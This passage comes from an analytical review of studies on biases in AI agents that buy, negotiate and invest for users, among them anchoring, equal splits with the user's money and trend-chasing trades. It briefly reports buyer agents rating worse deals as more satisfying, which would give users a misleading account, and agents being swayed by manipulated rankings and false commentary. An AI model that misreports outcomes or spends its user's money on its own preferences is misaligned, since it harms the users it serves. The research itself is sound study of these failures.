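The platform decides who gets the badges and the top positions. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a platform and its sellers each learning by trial and error what earns them the most, without communicating with each other. The platform chooses how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on sellers' payments, and also controls badges and decoys. The sellers choose how much to pay and how heavily to optimise their descriptions. Affonso ran each simulation 100 times, with six sellers and 20,000 rounds per run. The buyer's benefit is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

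| Who adapts | Buyer's average benefit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When only the sellers adapted, buyers benefited, because better sellers earned more per sale and could spend more on their descriptions. Buyers were harmed when the platform sold its top positions, because bad sellers could then buy higher positions, and optimised descriptions worked best where they were most visible. In a further test with fixed ranking rules, sellers' adaptation still helped buyers when payments counted for two thirds of the ranking, and harmed them only when the ranking depended entirely on payments.

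No language model took part in this simulation. The "agent" is a fixed formula,

$$U_i = 0.15\,q_i - 0.30\,p_i + B_i$$

where $q_i$ is quality, $p_i$ is price and $B_i$ adds up the biases. A place in the top three adds 0.90, first place another 0.40, and a badge 1.20. The best product has a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, and the worst has 0.20 and 0.32. Without the biases, their scores differ by only 0.054, so the formula is almost blind to the products themselves.

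An agent with this formula and no biases would choose nearly at random. By Affonso's numbers, the buyer's benefit would then be about 0.14, less than when the platform and the sellers both exploit the biases. The benefit is 0.303 in the fair market mainly because the platform puts the best product first and the agent follows the ranking. The simulation therefore supports the claim that a ranking can be used against an agent that relies on it, but it doesn't show that removing the biases alone would help.

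Real agents respond more strongly to price than the formula does. The gap between the cheapest and most expensive products changes the formula's score by 0.05, but would change it by about 0.69 if the formula responded to price as strongly as Claude Sonnet 4 did in ACES. Affonso also bases the position effect on the finding that Claude chose from the top row 77% of the time, while the ACES estimates imply only 59% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Tripling the weight on quality reduced the extra harm from joint adaptation, but much of it remained.

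Other assumptions also favour exploitation. The platform earns money only from sellers' payments, so it loses nothing when buyers get bad products. Buyers purchase something in every round and can't move to another shop. Sellers can't change their prices, so they can neither compete on price nor make the price increases that ACES suggests would be profitable. The 37% figure is best taken as an illustration of how the incentives could work, not a forecast.

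Affonso's point about predictability doesn't depend on these numbers. People differ, so a trick that sways one shopper may fail on the next. But millions of users may share a single model, and a listing that sways it once will probably sway it again, at least until the developer releases a new version.

Agents could also weaken a platform's hold over buyers. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), agents chose between Amazon sellers offering the same product, and some of the agents were told to focus on price or delivery time. The researchers compared these choices with those of the algorithm that picks Amazon's default seller, and they suggest that agents serving the user could counter that algorithm. To do so, agents need access to the shop. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), retailers are split over how much access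 to give agents, and pressure from shoppers is growing.

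## Agents that negotiate for a user

An agent that negotiates helps set the price through its offers, while one that buys from a shop can usually only accept or reject the listed price. A bias can therefore affect what a negotiating agent proposes as well as what it accepts.

A reservation price is the worst price at which someone would still rather trade than walk away. Suppose a user would pay up to $100 for a second-hand desk, and the owner would accept $60 or more. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and the $40 gap is the bargaining surplus. At $75, the user gains $25 and the owner gains $15. Normally, neither side knows the other's reservation price. The opening offer is the first price either side names.

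*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) uses the bargaining models of the economists John Nash and Ariel Rubinstein as its rational benchmark. Under Nash's solution, two parties in equally strong positions split the surplus equally, so the desk sells for $80. In Rubinstein's model, the two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay shrinks the surplus. If 90% of it remains after each round, the side that makes the first offer gets 1/(1 + 0.9) of the surplus, or about 53%. The price is then about $79 if the buyer opens and $81 if the seller does. Both sides have complete information in this model, so a seller would gain nothing by opening at $140.

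Three habits could move the price away from what the buyer's agent would otherwise have got:

| What the buyer's agent does | Price without the habit | Price with it | Cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors on an opening of $140 instead of $100, with an anchoring index of 0.3 | $80 | $92 | $12 |
| Offers an equal split to a seller who would have settled for $70 | $70 | $80 | $10 |
| Accepts a first offer of $95 when another seller would have asked for $75 | $75 | $95 | $20 |

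In the first two rows, the seller gains exactly what the buyer loses. In the third, the slower seller also loses a sale. Insisting on an equal split can also help the buyer. Against the $140 seller, it would save the user $12. If the agent anchored so strongly that it paid $105, the user would have been better off not buying the desk.

### High opening offers

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents negotiate the price of 161 items listed on Craigslist. Each agent had a target price but no reservation price. In one condition, the researchers told the seller to open with a price above its target. In another, they also warned the buyer about this tactic. They ran 322 negotiations per condition for each of four models, with the same model on both sides.

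Their score depends on reservation prices that the agents never saw, so the table converts it into the price's position between the buyer's target (0%) and the seller's target (100%).

| Model | Ordinary negotiation | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 97% | 83% |

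Buyers paid more when sellers opened high, but anchoring may not explain all of the increase. In a negotiation over a flat, the buyer's target was $1,530 and the seller's was $2,550. In the ordinary version, the seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150. When told to open high, it opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The opening rose by $200 and the final price by $300, which is more than anchoring on the opening would normally produce. The seller also conceded less when told to open high, perhaps because the instruction made it bargain harder throughout.

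A high opening can also be informative, since a seller with a high reservation price has reason to start high. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a set of negotiation tests, randomises how harsh the counterpart's opening is so that an agent can't simply infer the reservation price from it. A clean test of anchoring would also need a seller that follows the same concession rule after every opening.

Takenami and colleagues also tested two reasoning models as buyers. OpenAI's o1, bargaining against GPT-4o, agreed on prices 55% of the way to the seller's target in ordinary negotiations and 83% after high openings. It paid less than GPT-4o did as the buyer in both conditions, but it was no less anchored, since high openings raised its prices by about as much. With a warning, its average fell to 69%. The average for QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen 2.5, rose from 50% to 67% after high openings and fell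 to 49% with a warning. Reasoning seems to help mainly when the agent has been warned about anchoring, though two models are too few to establish this.

After each negotiation, the agents filled in a satisfaction questionnaire. In 32 of the 50 GPT-4o cases that Takenami and colleagues examined, the buyer reported more satisfaction after a high opening offer, although prices were higher. They suggest that a large concession from the seller looks like a success to the buyer. A user who asks the agent whether it got a good deal could therefore get a misleading answer.

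A low opening offer can work in the user's favour. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), agents using a method called TMI made opening offers that were lower than those of agents using ordinary reasoning by 3.74% of the list price. They then raised their offers by more, but still settled lower by 1.95% of the list price, about half the initial difference. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the result can't be attributed to the opening offer alone.

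Agents can learn through training to start with a low offer and raise it gradually. In one negotiation in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained buyer with a budget of $56 did this with a seller whose cost was $23.24. They settled at $30, almost $10 below the price that would have split the surplus equally.

In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), prices were generally higher when sellers opened with higher offers, and lowest when the buyer made the first offer. The second result is weaker evidence of anchoring, because making the first offer is also an advantage in Rubinstein's bargaining model.

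### Equal splits

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, tested ten open-weight models on a version of the dictator game. Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If B accepts, A keeps the rest, and if B refuses, A keeps everything. A can keep the whole pot by offering nothing, so any larger offer is a gift.

Most models offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot, but several models' offers depended heavily on whose money it seemed to be. The prompts either asked the model to advise Player A, described the game and told the model to assume A's role, or addressed the model directly as a participant. The table gives the estimated offers for some of the models.

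| Model | Advising Player A | Assuming Player A's role | Addressed as a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers then estimated how much each model disliked inequality, using a formula adapted from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

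$$v(p) = (1 - p) - \alpha \max(1 - 2p,\, 0) - \beta \max(2p - 1,\, 0)$$

The first term is what A keeps, the second is A's discomfort at getting more than B, and the third is A's discomfort at getting less. When the offer is below half, each extra dollar offered costs A a dollar and relieves discomfort worth $2\alpha$. So A should offer half if $\alpha$ is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below.

Cook and colleagues put the human value of $\alpha$ at about 0.42. Of the nine models they could estimate, eight had values between 1.5 and 3.7, and Llama 4 Maverick had a value of 0.17. They couldn't estimate a value for Gemma 3 because it never offered anything, so its answers didn't vary enough. The human figure may be slightly off, because Fehr and Schmidt originally used $\alpha$ for the dislike of getting less. If the human estimates follow that convention, the right figure is about 0.49, still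 far below those of the eight models.

Some of this apparent generosity may come from misunderstanding the game. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40% was that people commonly accept offers of around 40% to 50%. Acceptance would matter in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but here a refusal leaves A with the whole pot. Gemma 3 offered nothing, but its reasoning contained a similar mistake, because it relied on B accepting "something rather than nothing". The formula attributes every generous offer to a dislike of inequality, even if the offer results from misreading the rules.

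Changing the story made the models less generous. In one version, a currency trader with a position worth $100,000 could offer it to a buyer at a discount of $p$, and would get the full $100,000 if the buyer refused. The payoffs had the same structure as before, but both Llama 4 models offered no discount, and the other models' offers generally moved towards zero. Their explanations suggest this was partly because the new story made them rely less on what they knew about the famous games. Buying a desk looks more like the currency trade than the dictator game, so the original offers may exaggerate how generous an agent would be when bargaining.

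Giving the models a character had much less effect. Cook and colleagues had them play 60 fictional people, and differences between these characters explained less than 6% of the variation in offers for six of the seven models in this test. For the seventh, Gemma 3, they explained about two thirds.

### Fairness with someone else's money

Phi 4 and OLMo 2 advised Player A to give away half the pot for nothing in return, which is bad advice if A is a client who wants as much money as possible. Unlike a person who generously shares her own money, an agent that shares its user's money without permission makes the user pay for the agent's preference.

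Real bargaining gives an agent better reasons to be fair. A seller who feels insulted by an offer of $61 may refuse to deal, and the buyer would then lose a gain of up to $39. The user may have to deal with the seller again, or may not want to drive a hard bargain. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded belongings for employees. One participant told his agent that he wanted his coworkers to think of him "as nice and not a haggler", so an agent that got him the lowest possible price would have served him badly.

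These reasons depend on what the user wants, so the agent shouldn't replace them with a general preference for fairness. If the user has asked for the lowest price and the agent offers half even though it expects a smaller offer to succeed, it is biased. If the user has given no instructions, an equal split is a guess about her preferences, and it would be better to ask her.

In practice, an agent can't split the surplus equally because it doesn't know the other side's reservation price, but it can meet halfway between the two offers. In Project Deal, a seller's agent suggested about $75 for a broken folding bike, and the buyer's agent proposed $55. The seller's agent offered to "split the difference" at $65, and the buyer's agent agreed. A buyer's agent that always meets halfway pays $1 more for every $2 the seller adds to the asking price, even though the split looks fair. For the desk,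 meeting halfway between $60 and $140 would give the seller the entire surplus.

### Taking the first tolerable offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents message the agents of restaurants or building contractors, receive offers and pay. The customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. This bias was weakest for GPT-4.1 in one of the two markets, where it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first offer in some conditions.

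The agents mostly stopped before comparing any offers. Bansal and colleagues describe this as anchoring on the first proposal, but an anchored agent would still look at later offers. They also suggest that the agents settle for the first acceptable offer, which fits this behaviour better.

Accepting the first offer can be sensible. Suppose three sellers each ask a random price between $60 and $100 for the same desk. A single offer averages $80 and the lowest of three averages $70, so waiting for all three is worthwhile if it costs the user less than $10. If the offers are identical, the user loses nothing by taking the first. The high rate at which agents accept first offers therefore doesn't show by itself how much money users lose.

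In the same market, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome for customers when they received the three businesses that best matched the request, so taking early offers can't have hurt customers much in that case. When agents got 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 4.3% with GPT-4o.

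Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact unsuitable businesses and then accept their early offers. This may be part of the reason, but GPT-4o was among the models most inclined to take the first offer and still lost the least. How well an agent chooses which businesses to contact may matter more than how readily it accepts the first offer.

### Weak bargaining

An agent can also get a bad price because it lacks skill. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), agents and people bargained over a deal in which both sides could accept any price from $225,000 to $235,000. People reliably settled around the midpoint. As sellers, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini revealed early on the lowest price they would accept, which left them little to bargain with. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* describes buyers, especially those running on small models, that make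 an offer and then a lower one. People rarely do this, since their offers normally move towards agreement.

Project Deal gives some idea of how much an agent's negotiating skill is worth when it trades real goods. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then negotiated without further human involvement. The company ran the market four times, twice with Claude Opus 4.5 representing everyone and twice with each person given a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

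Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less (the median price was $12). The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bike when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Employees didn't seem to notice the disadvantage, since they rated the two models' deals equally fair.

Some of Haiku's disadvantage could come from stronger anchoring or a stronger preference for equal splits, but Project Deal can't show this because it didn't control the opening offers. In one case, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several buyers competed for it. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and got $35. Haiku's lower opening price and the lack of competing buyers probably both reduced the sale price.

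*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) has agents haggle over real consumer products in a more controlled setting. Both agents know the retail price, but only the buyer knows the user's budget and only the seller knows the wholesale cost, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*. The instructions forbid the buyer to exceed the budget and the seller to go below cost, so a buyer that overspends has failed to follow an instruction, whether or not it is biased.

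### Missing or badly stated instructions

An agent can also bargain well for the wrong thing. In Project Deal, after an interview of less than ten minutes, one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tried the same idea with books that employees wanted to give away. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mostly because the agents knew too little about their users.

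Findings differ on how much the user's instructions matter. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more, and the $6 difference was no longer significant after Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. In Project Swap, too, the choice of model affected negotiation results more than the instructions did.

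By contrast, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found in *Agentic Interactions* that outcomes depended heavily on who wrote the agent's instructions. They asked people to write instructions for buying and selling agents, paired the agents with different opponents, and compared the results with negotiations between humans. Outcomes varied at least as much between agents as between people. They call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" in the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025).

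The methods may explain part of the disagreement. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed each person and Anthropic prepared a prompt that included the answers, which could have made up for vague or clumsy instructions. In *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote the instructions themselves. If this difference is the reason, a short interview before each negotiation could help users who write poor prompts.

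Researchers would have to change one thing at a time to separate these causes. If only an uninformative opening offer changes and the agreed price moves with it, the agent is anchoring. If a stronger model gets a better price with the same instructions and opponent, skill is probably part of the difference, although the stronger model could also be less biased. If the same model gets a better price after a different person writes the prompt, the instructions caused the difference.

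### Biases without a bargaining test

None of these bargaining experiments tests for relative thinking. A test could have an agent bargain over a $100 desk and a $10,000 car, each with a surplus of $40 and the same cost per round. An agent that gave up sooner on the car would be thinking relatively. Takenami and colleagues' score would hide this error because it measures prices relative to the gap between the two targets. On that scale, a $1 difference in the price of a stool with targets of $13 and $15 counts as much as a $510 difference in the price of the flat.

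Evidence on framing is also missing. Bansal and colleagues tested a tactic they call "loss aversion", in which a restaurant's description included a warning about food poisoning at its competitors. But the warning adds a false claim about the competitors, so it doesn't test framing.

The evidence that agents favor equal splits comes mainly from the dictator game and isolated cases such as the folding bike. A direct test would tell the buyer's agent that the seller will accept any price from $60, that the user wants to pay as little as possible, and that the user and seller will never meet again. An agent that still offered $80 would be giving away $20 of its user's money.

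## Agents that invest for a user

No portfolio is best for everyone, so an investment agent needs to know its user's tastes. A standard formula from portfolio theory shows where those tastes come in. It gives the share of a user's savings to put in stocks as

$$\text{share} = \frac{m}{\gamma\,\sigma^2}$$

where $m$ is the yearly return expected from stocks beyond that of a safe account, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of stock returns, and $\gamma$ is the user's aversion to risk. Suppose $m$ is 6% and $\sigma$ is 20%. A user with a $\gamma$ of 3 should hold 50% in stocks, and a more cautious one with a $\gamma$ of 6 should hold 25%. Neither user is making a mistake. Patience is also a matter of taste and circumstances, since someone buying a house next year has good reason to invest differently from someone saving for retirement.

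An agent that knows these tastes can still go wrong in two ways. The first is an error of belief. After a few good months, it might raise its estimate of $m$ from 6% to 9% without good reason, which would push the two users' shares up to 75% and 37.5%. The second is an unstable preference. The agent might keep its forecast but invest more because of how a price chart looks, as if the user had suddenly become bolder.

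### Forecasting a series

Bini and colleagues tested for errors of belief with a forecasting task that Afrouzi and colleagues had given to people in 2023. The numbers follow

$$x_t = \rho\, x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 20. The persistence $\rho$ is the fraction of each value that carries over to the next. The series could represent a company's profits relative to their long-run average.

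If $\rho$ is 0.4 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast for the next value is 20. A model that forecasts 35 is acting as if $\rho$ were 0.7, and this is its perceived persistence. Bini and colleagues estimated it from many forecasts with the regression

$$F_t x_{t+s} = c + \hat{\rho}^{\,s} x_t + u_t$$

where $F_t x_{t+s}$ is the forecast made at time $t$ for $s$ steps ahead, $\hat{\rho}$ is the perceived persistence, $c$ is a constant and $u_t$ is the unexplained part.

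The experiment used 100 simulated series for each of six values of the persistence $\rho$, from 0 to 1. The models received a plot of the first 40 values and forecast two future ones. The next value then appeared, and they forecast again, for five rounds in all. Six of the twelve models in the study could read images. The three large ones (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) came close to the true persistence when forecasting one step ahead. The three smaller ones (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) overestimated it, as people do, and by more when the true value was low.

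The large models also overestimated persistence when they forecast five steps ahead, but their forecast errors may be smaller than this suggests. Suppose $\rho$ is 0 and the latest value is 50, so the best forecast is 0. A five-step forecast of 5 is off by only a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, but it implies a perceived persistence of 0.63, because 0.63 to the fifth power is about 0.1. The same perceived persistence one step ahead would mean a forecast of about 32.

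In a third version, the prompt gave the form of the equation and said that $\rho$ was between 0 and 1. The large models' one-step forecasts became more biased, while the same information had made no difference to people. Some of this shift could be reasonable. The benchmark assumes that the forecaster knows $\rho$, but when the true value is 0, a forecaster can only estimate it to within about 0.16 from 40 values. A careful forecaster who learns that $\rho$ can't be negative should therefore guess that it is slightly above 0.

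### Forecasting stock returns

Real stock returns give an agent less to extrapolate from. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o did the same task as people in more than a thousand past contests, ranking ten stocks by their expected return over the next week. The model saw twelve weeks of returns without company names, so it couldn't recall what happened next.

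Both the model and the human contestants favoured stocks that had recently done well, giving the most weight to the latest week. But weekly returns in this sample tended to reverse, so the stocks the model ranked higher tended to have lower returns afterwards. The model still extrapolated when it was shown price charts instead of numbers. This agrees with the results of Bini and colleagues' task, where GPT-4o was one of the smaller models that overestimated persistence.

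The model's forecasts were also too optimistic. Across 10,000 cases, its forecasts of the next month's return averaged 2.2%. The past returns in its input averaged 1.4%, and the actual returns the next month averaged 1.15%. Compounded over a year, 2.2% a month is about 30% and 1.15% is about 15%. An agent that used such forecasts in the formula above would put far too much of its user's money in stocks.

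It judged the range of outcomes better. Its 80% intervals contained the actual return 76.9% of the time, much better than company executives did in an earlier survey. Still, a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of past returns would have done slightly better, at 79%.

### Investing from a chart

Bini and colleagues based their second task on Bose and colleagues' (2022) experiment with people. They showed six models 2017 price charts for 1,000 US stocks, giving each model every chart four times. For each stock, the models divided 1,000 monetary units between the stock and a safe bank account for the next 12 months.

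The main measure was a stock's visual salience, an average of its daily returns that gives more weight to the days most likely to catch a viewer's eye. A machine-learning algorithm supplied the weights. Two stocks with the same gain for the year can differ in visual salience if one had its best days at a conspicuous point on the chart. A second measure was the correlation between a stock's daily returns and these weights. Both measures had predicted how much people invested, even after the researchers accounted for prospect theory.

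The larger models' investments depended more positively on these measures than the smaller models' did, and most of the differences were statistically significant. Bini and colleagues conclude that larger models behave more like people in this task. However, the smaller models invested less in visually salient stocks, so a positive difference could also mean that a larger model ignored salience. For example, if the effect is −2 in a small model and 0 in a large one, the difference is +2, even though the large model is less sensitive to the chart. Bini and colleagues suggest that avoiding salient stocks could be rational if other investors have made them too expensive.

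The task may also not isolate preferences. A model might invest in a stock with a conspicuous rise because it predicts that the rise will continue, which would be a mistaken belief rather than a preference. Asking for a forecast alongside each investment would help separate the two. Giving the model the same returns in a table would show whether the picture itself matters.

### Whose tastes the agent uses

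If a user doesn't state her tolerance for risk, the agent has to use some default. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), an early attempt to measure such defaults, Ross, Kim and Lo gave nine models standard economic games and fitted utility functions to their answers. They first tested whether each model could give coherent answers, and only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed for gambles. Both were less averse than people to losses, and to risk when only gains were at stake. When only losses were at stake, GPT-4 was cautious but GPT-4 Turbo preferred to gamble.

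To measure patience, the researchers offered a choice between some amount now and $1,000 after a delay of between one month and 50 years. They described the answers with

$$U(x,d) = \frac{x}{1+kd}$$

where $x$ is the amount, $d$ the delay and $k$ the degree of impatience. With a $k$ of 0.1 per year, $1,000 in ten years is worth $500 today. With a $k$ of 0.3, it is worth $250. All the models that passed the test were more impatient than people, which Ross, Kim and Lo regard as largely irrational. But at 5% interest, $87 today grows to about $1,000 in 50 years, so taking even $100 now can be sensible for someone who can invest it.

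Instructions didn't reliably change GPT-4's preferences. Telling it not to be averse to risk or losses made it more averse to losses in some cases. When asked for advice, it suggested that senior citizens be less averse to losses than teenagers, although people are usually advised to take less risk as they age.

Buchanan and Foster also used their portfolio test to estimate how risk averse each of their twelve models was. They assumed that a model values a portfolio at

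$$V = \mu - \beta\,(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, both in percent, and $\beta$ is aversion to risk. Every model was risk averse, but $\beta$ ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114.

For example, suppose a safer portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%. According to the formula, each model would switch to a portfolio with a standard deviation of 25% if that portfolio's expected return reached the figure in the table.

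| Model | Return needed to switch |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 7.2% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 9.1% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 12.5% |

If the riskier portfolio offered 8%, an agent running on Claude 4.6 Sonnet would probably choose it and one running on GPT-4o would not, even for the same user. These figures are approximate, especially for Claude, whose choices fit the formula less well than the other models' did. They also describe answers given without reasoning, and reasoning models tend to be closer to risk-neutral.

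Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards chosen levels of risk aversion. On portfolios the model hadn't seen in training, they measured a $\beta$ of 0.000087 when aiming for 0.0001, and 0.00456 when aiming for 0.0045. So a developer can give a model a client's attitude to risk quite precisely, at least for simple choices like these. But the more cautious version became more sensitive to the addition of an inferior third portfolio, and its score for ignoring such options fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

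### Simulated trading

In a simulated market, agents' trades affect prices. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, in markets for a single stock. In each market, 20 copies of one model traded with each other for 20 rounds. The stock paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round and cash earned 5% interest, so a share was worth 0.7 / 0.05, or 14. The prompt stated this value, and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end.

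The agents seemed to show the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. They were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above what they had paid. The difference was 1.6 to 3.3 points after controlling for the agents' price forecasts.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each agent started with four shares, which the researchers treated as bought for 14, the share's true value. An agent that hadn't bought any more therefore had a "gain" only when the price was above that value, which is when it should sell. A cleaner test would give agents different purchase prices for the same stock and compare their decisions at the same market price.

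The agents also extrapolated from recent price changes. A 10% rise in the latest round was associated with return forecasts about 1.2 points higher for the current round and 4 to 6 points higher for the next ten rounds. The share's true value never changed, so expecting a long rise looks like a mistake, but a forecast of a short rise could be right if other agents were about to buy for the same reason.

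The agents' trades followed their forecasts more closely than human investors' trades usually do. People often fail to act on their expectations because they aren't paying attention or because trading takes effort, and this limits the damage when the expectations are wrong. An agent that checks its portfolio every few minutes doesn't have this protection.

Bubble size depended heavily on the model. The typical gap between the price and the true value of 14 was 10.7 with Llama 3.1 70B and 5.3 with GPT-4o, but only 0.2 with the newer Llama 3.3 70B. So an agent can extrapolate in its forecasts without causing a large bubble.

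Evidence on loss aversion in trading is thinner. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), simulated traders with strong loss aversion were more likely than others to keep their trading style after losses. But their loss aversion appears to have been part of the characters they were assigned. If so, the result shows that models can play a loss-averse trader, but not that they are loss averse by default.

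### Trading at live prices

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, report on two trading platforms that their own company runs. On the first, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts for 21 days in February and March 2026. One model, Qwen3-235B, traded twelve memecoins (highly speculative tokens) for every account. The second platform ran from June 2026 and let users create agents that traded with borrowed money. Most of its accounts used pretend money at live prices, so this platform falls between an experiment and a real market.

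The median account on the first platform lost about half its value, and only 16.2% of accounts made a profit. These losses don't measure bias, because memecoins are very risky and each trade cost 2.3% in fees. Fees alone would halve an account that traded its entire balance thirty times.

The second platform gives clearer evidence about risk. Its users set their risk tolerance with a slider, and the agents borrowed more at higher settings, as they should. But they didn't adjust for how risky the asset was. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions into six groups by how much the asset's price had been moving. In every group, the median position was five times the money staked on it. A typical hourly price move therefore changed the value of that stake by about 1.5% in the calmest group and about 9% in the most volatile, which is nearly six times the risk for the same user tolerance. Forced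 closures, which happen when losses use up the stake, rose from 0.7% of positions in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile.

The agents also chased recent gains. They opened positions in assets that had risen by more than 0.75% in the previous hour about 2.5 times as often as they would have by choosing at random. These assets had gained an average of 1.4% over the four hours before the trade and lost 0.07% over the four hours after it, though the loss could be due to chance. This behavior resembles the extrapolation in the forecasting experiments, although some users had asked for agents that follow trends.

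The screen display also affected which assets agents chose. It listed the three with the largest gains, and agents chose the third about 1.75 times as often as the unlisted fourth.

Agents showed little sign of taking profits too early. Although 43% of positions were up by at least 3% at some point in the first 24 hours, almost half of those ended in a loss. This isn't a proper test of the disposition effect, because it doesn't compare how readily agents sold winners and losers, and the best moment to sell is obvious only afterwards.

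### The same error in many accounts

On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts on the first platform bought the same token within an hour. The accounts' holdings also became more alike over the three weeks. Sharing a model probably contributed to this, but the set-up may have too. All the agents saw similar prompts and had only twelve tokens to choose from, and the platform periodically eliminated the weakest token, which gave them a reason to buy the strong ones.

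A shared wrong belief affects users whatever their appetite for risk. In the example at the start of this section, the forecast of 9% instead of 6% led both the bold user and the cautious one to hold 50% more stock than they should. If thousands of accounts buy extra stock at once, they push up the price they pay, and they may push it down again when they all sell.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why adding more agents doesn't solve this. They split each agent's trade into a part that responds to the gap between price and true value, and a remainder. If the remainders have variance $v$ and an average correlation of $c$, the variance of their average across $N$ agents is

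$$\frac{(1-c)\,v}{N} + c\,v$$

The first term shrinks as agents are added, but the second does not. Tests of seven models in 64 market scenarios gave a $v$ of 0.021 and a $c\,v$ of 0.010. With 100 agents, the variance would still be about 0.010, compared with 0.0002 if the agents were independent. Accounts that all run the same model would probably be even more alike than these seven models were.

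The correlation was higher between more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. These results are tentative, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and each model appears in six of them. They fit an earlier finding by Chen, Green and colleagues that GPT-4o's and Claude's forecasts for the US stock market correlated at 0.78. Some of that agreement could be sensible, since both models received data on the same past returns.

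Acting alike isn't always harmful. In Ross, So and colleagues' simulated market, prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers also tested the market after giving every agent false commentary claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When only language models traded, the gap between price and value was then five to seven times as large as with random traders. This shows how a shared false source can mislead all the agents. But the commentary also told them to trade on the lower estimate, so the result is weaker evidence of errors they would make unprompted.

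The same problem can arise within a single portfolio. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a system in which 21 agents each build a portfolio by a different method and then review each other's work. If they all run on one model, their seemingly varied portfolios could amount to "a single hidden bet". The methods use fixed formulas, which reduce this risk, so it lies mainly in how the agents judge the results.

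The evidence for mixing models as a remedy is uneven. Ouyang and Sui also ran markets split equally between two models. In these, GPT-4o mini's typical pricing error fell from 10.3 to 7.3. Llama 3.3 70B had priced the stock almost perfectly by itself, but its error rose from 0.2 to 2.9 in the mixed markets.

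## When an agent's bias costs the user, and what reduces it

A bias costs the user money only if it leads the agent to a worse choice. The user's loss is the value of the best available choice minus the value of the agent's choice, where the user's own aims determine both values. For a purchase, this is

$$L = \max_j\,(v_j - p_j) - (v_a - p_a)$$

where $v_j$ is what product $j$ is worth to the user, $p_j$ is its full price, and $a$ is the product the agent bought.

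Suppose a user needs a desk lamp and a shop has three:

| Lamp | Worth to the user | Full price | Net benefit | Loss if the agent buys it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
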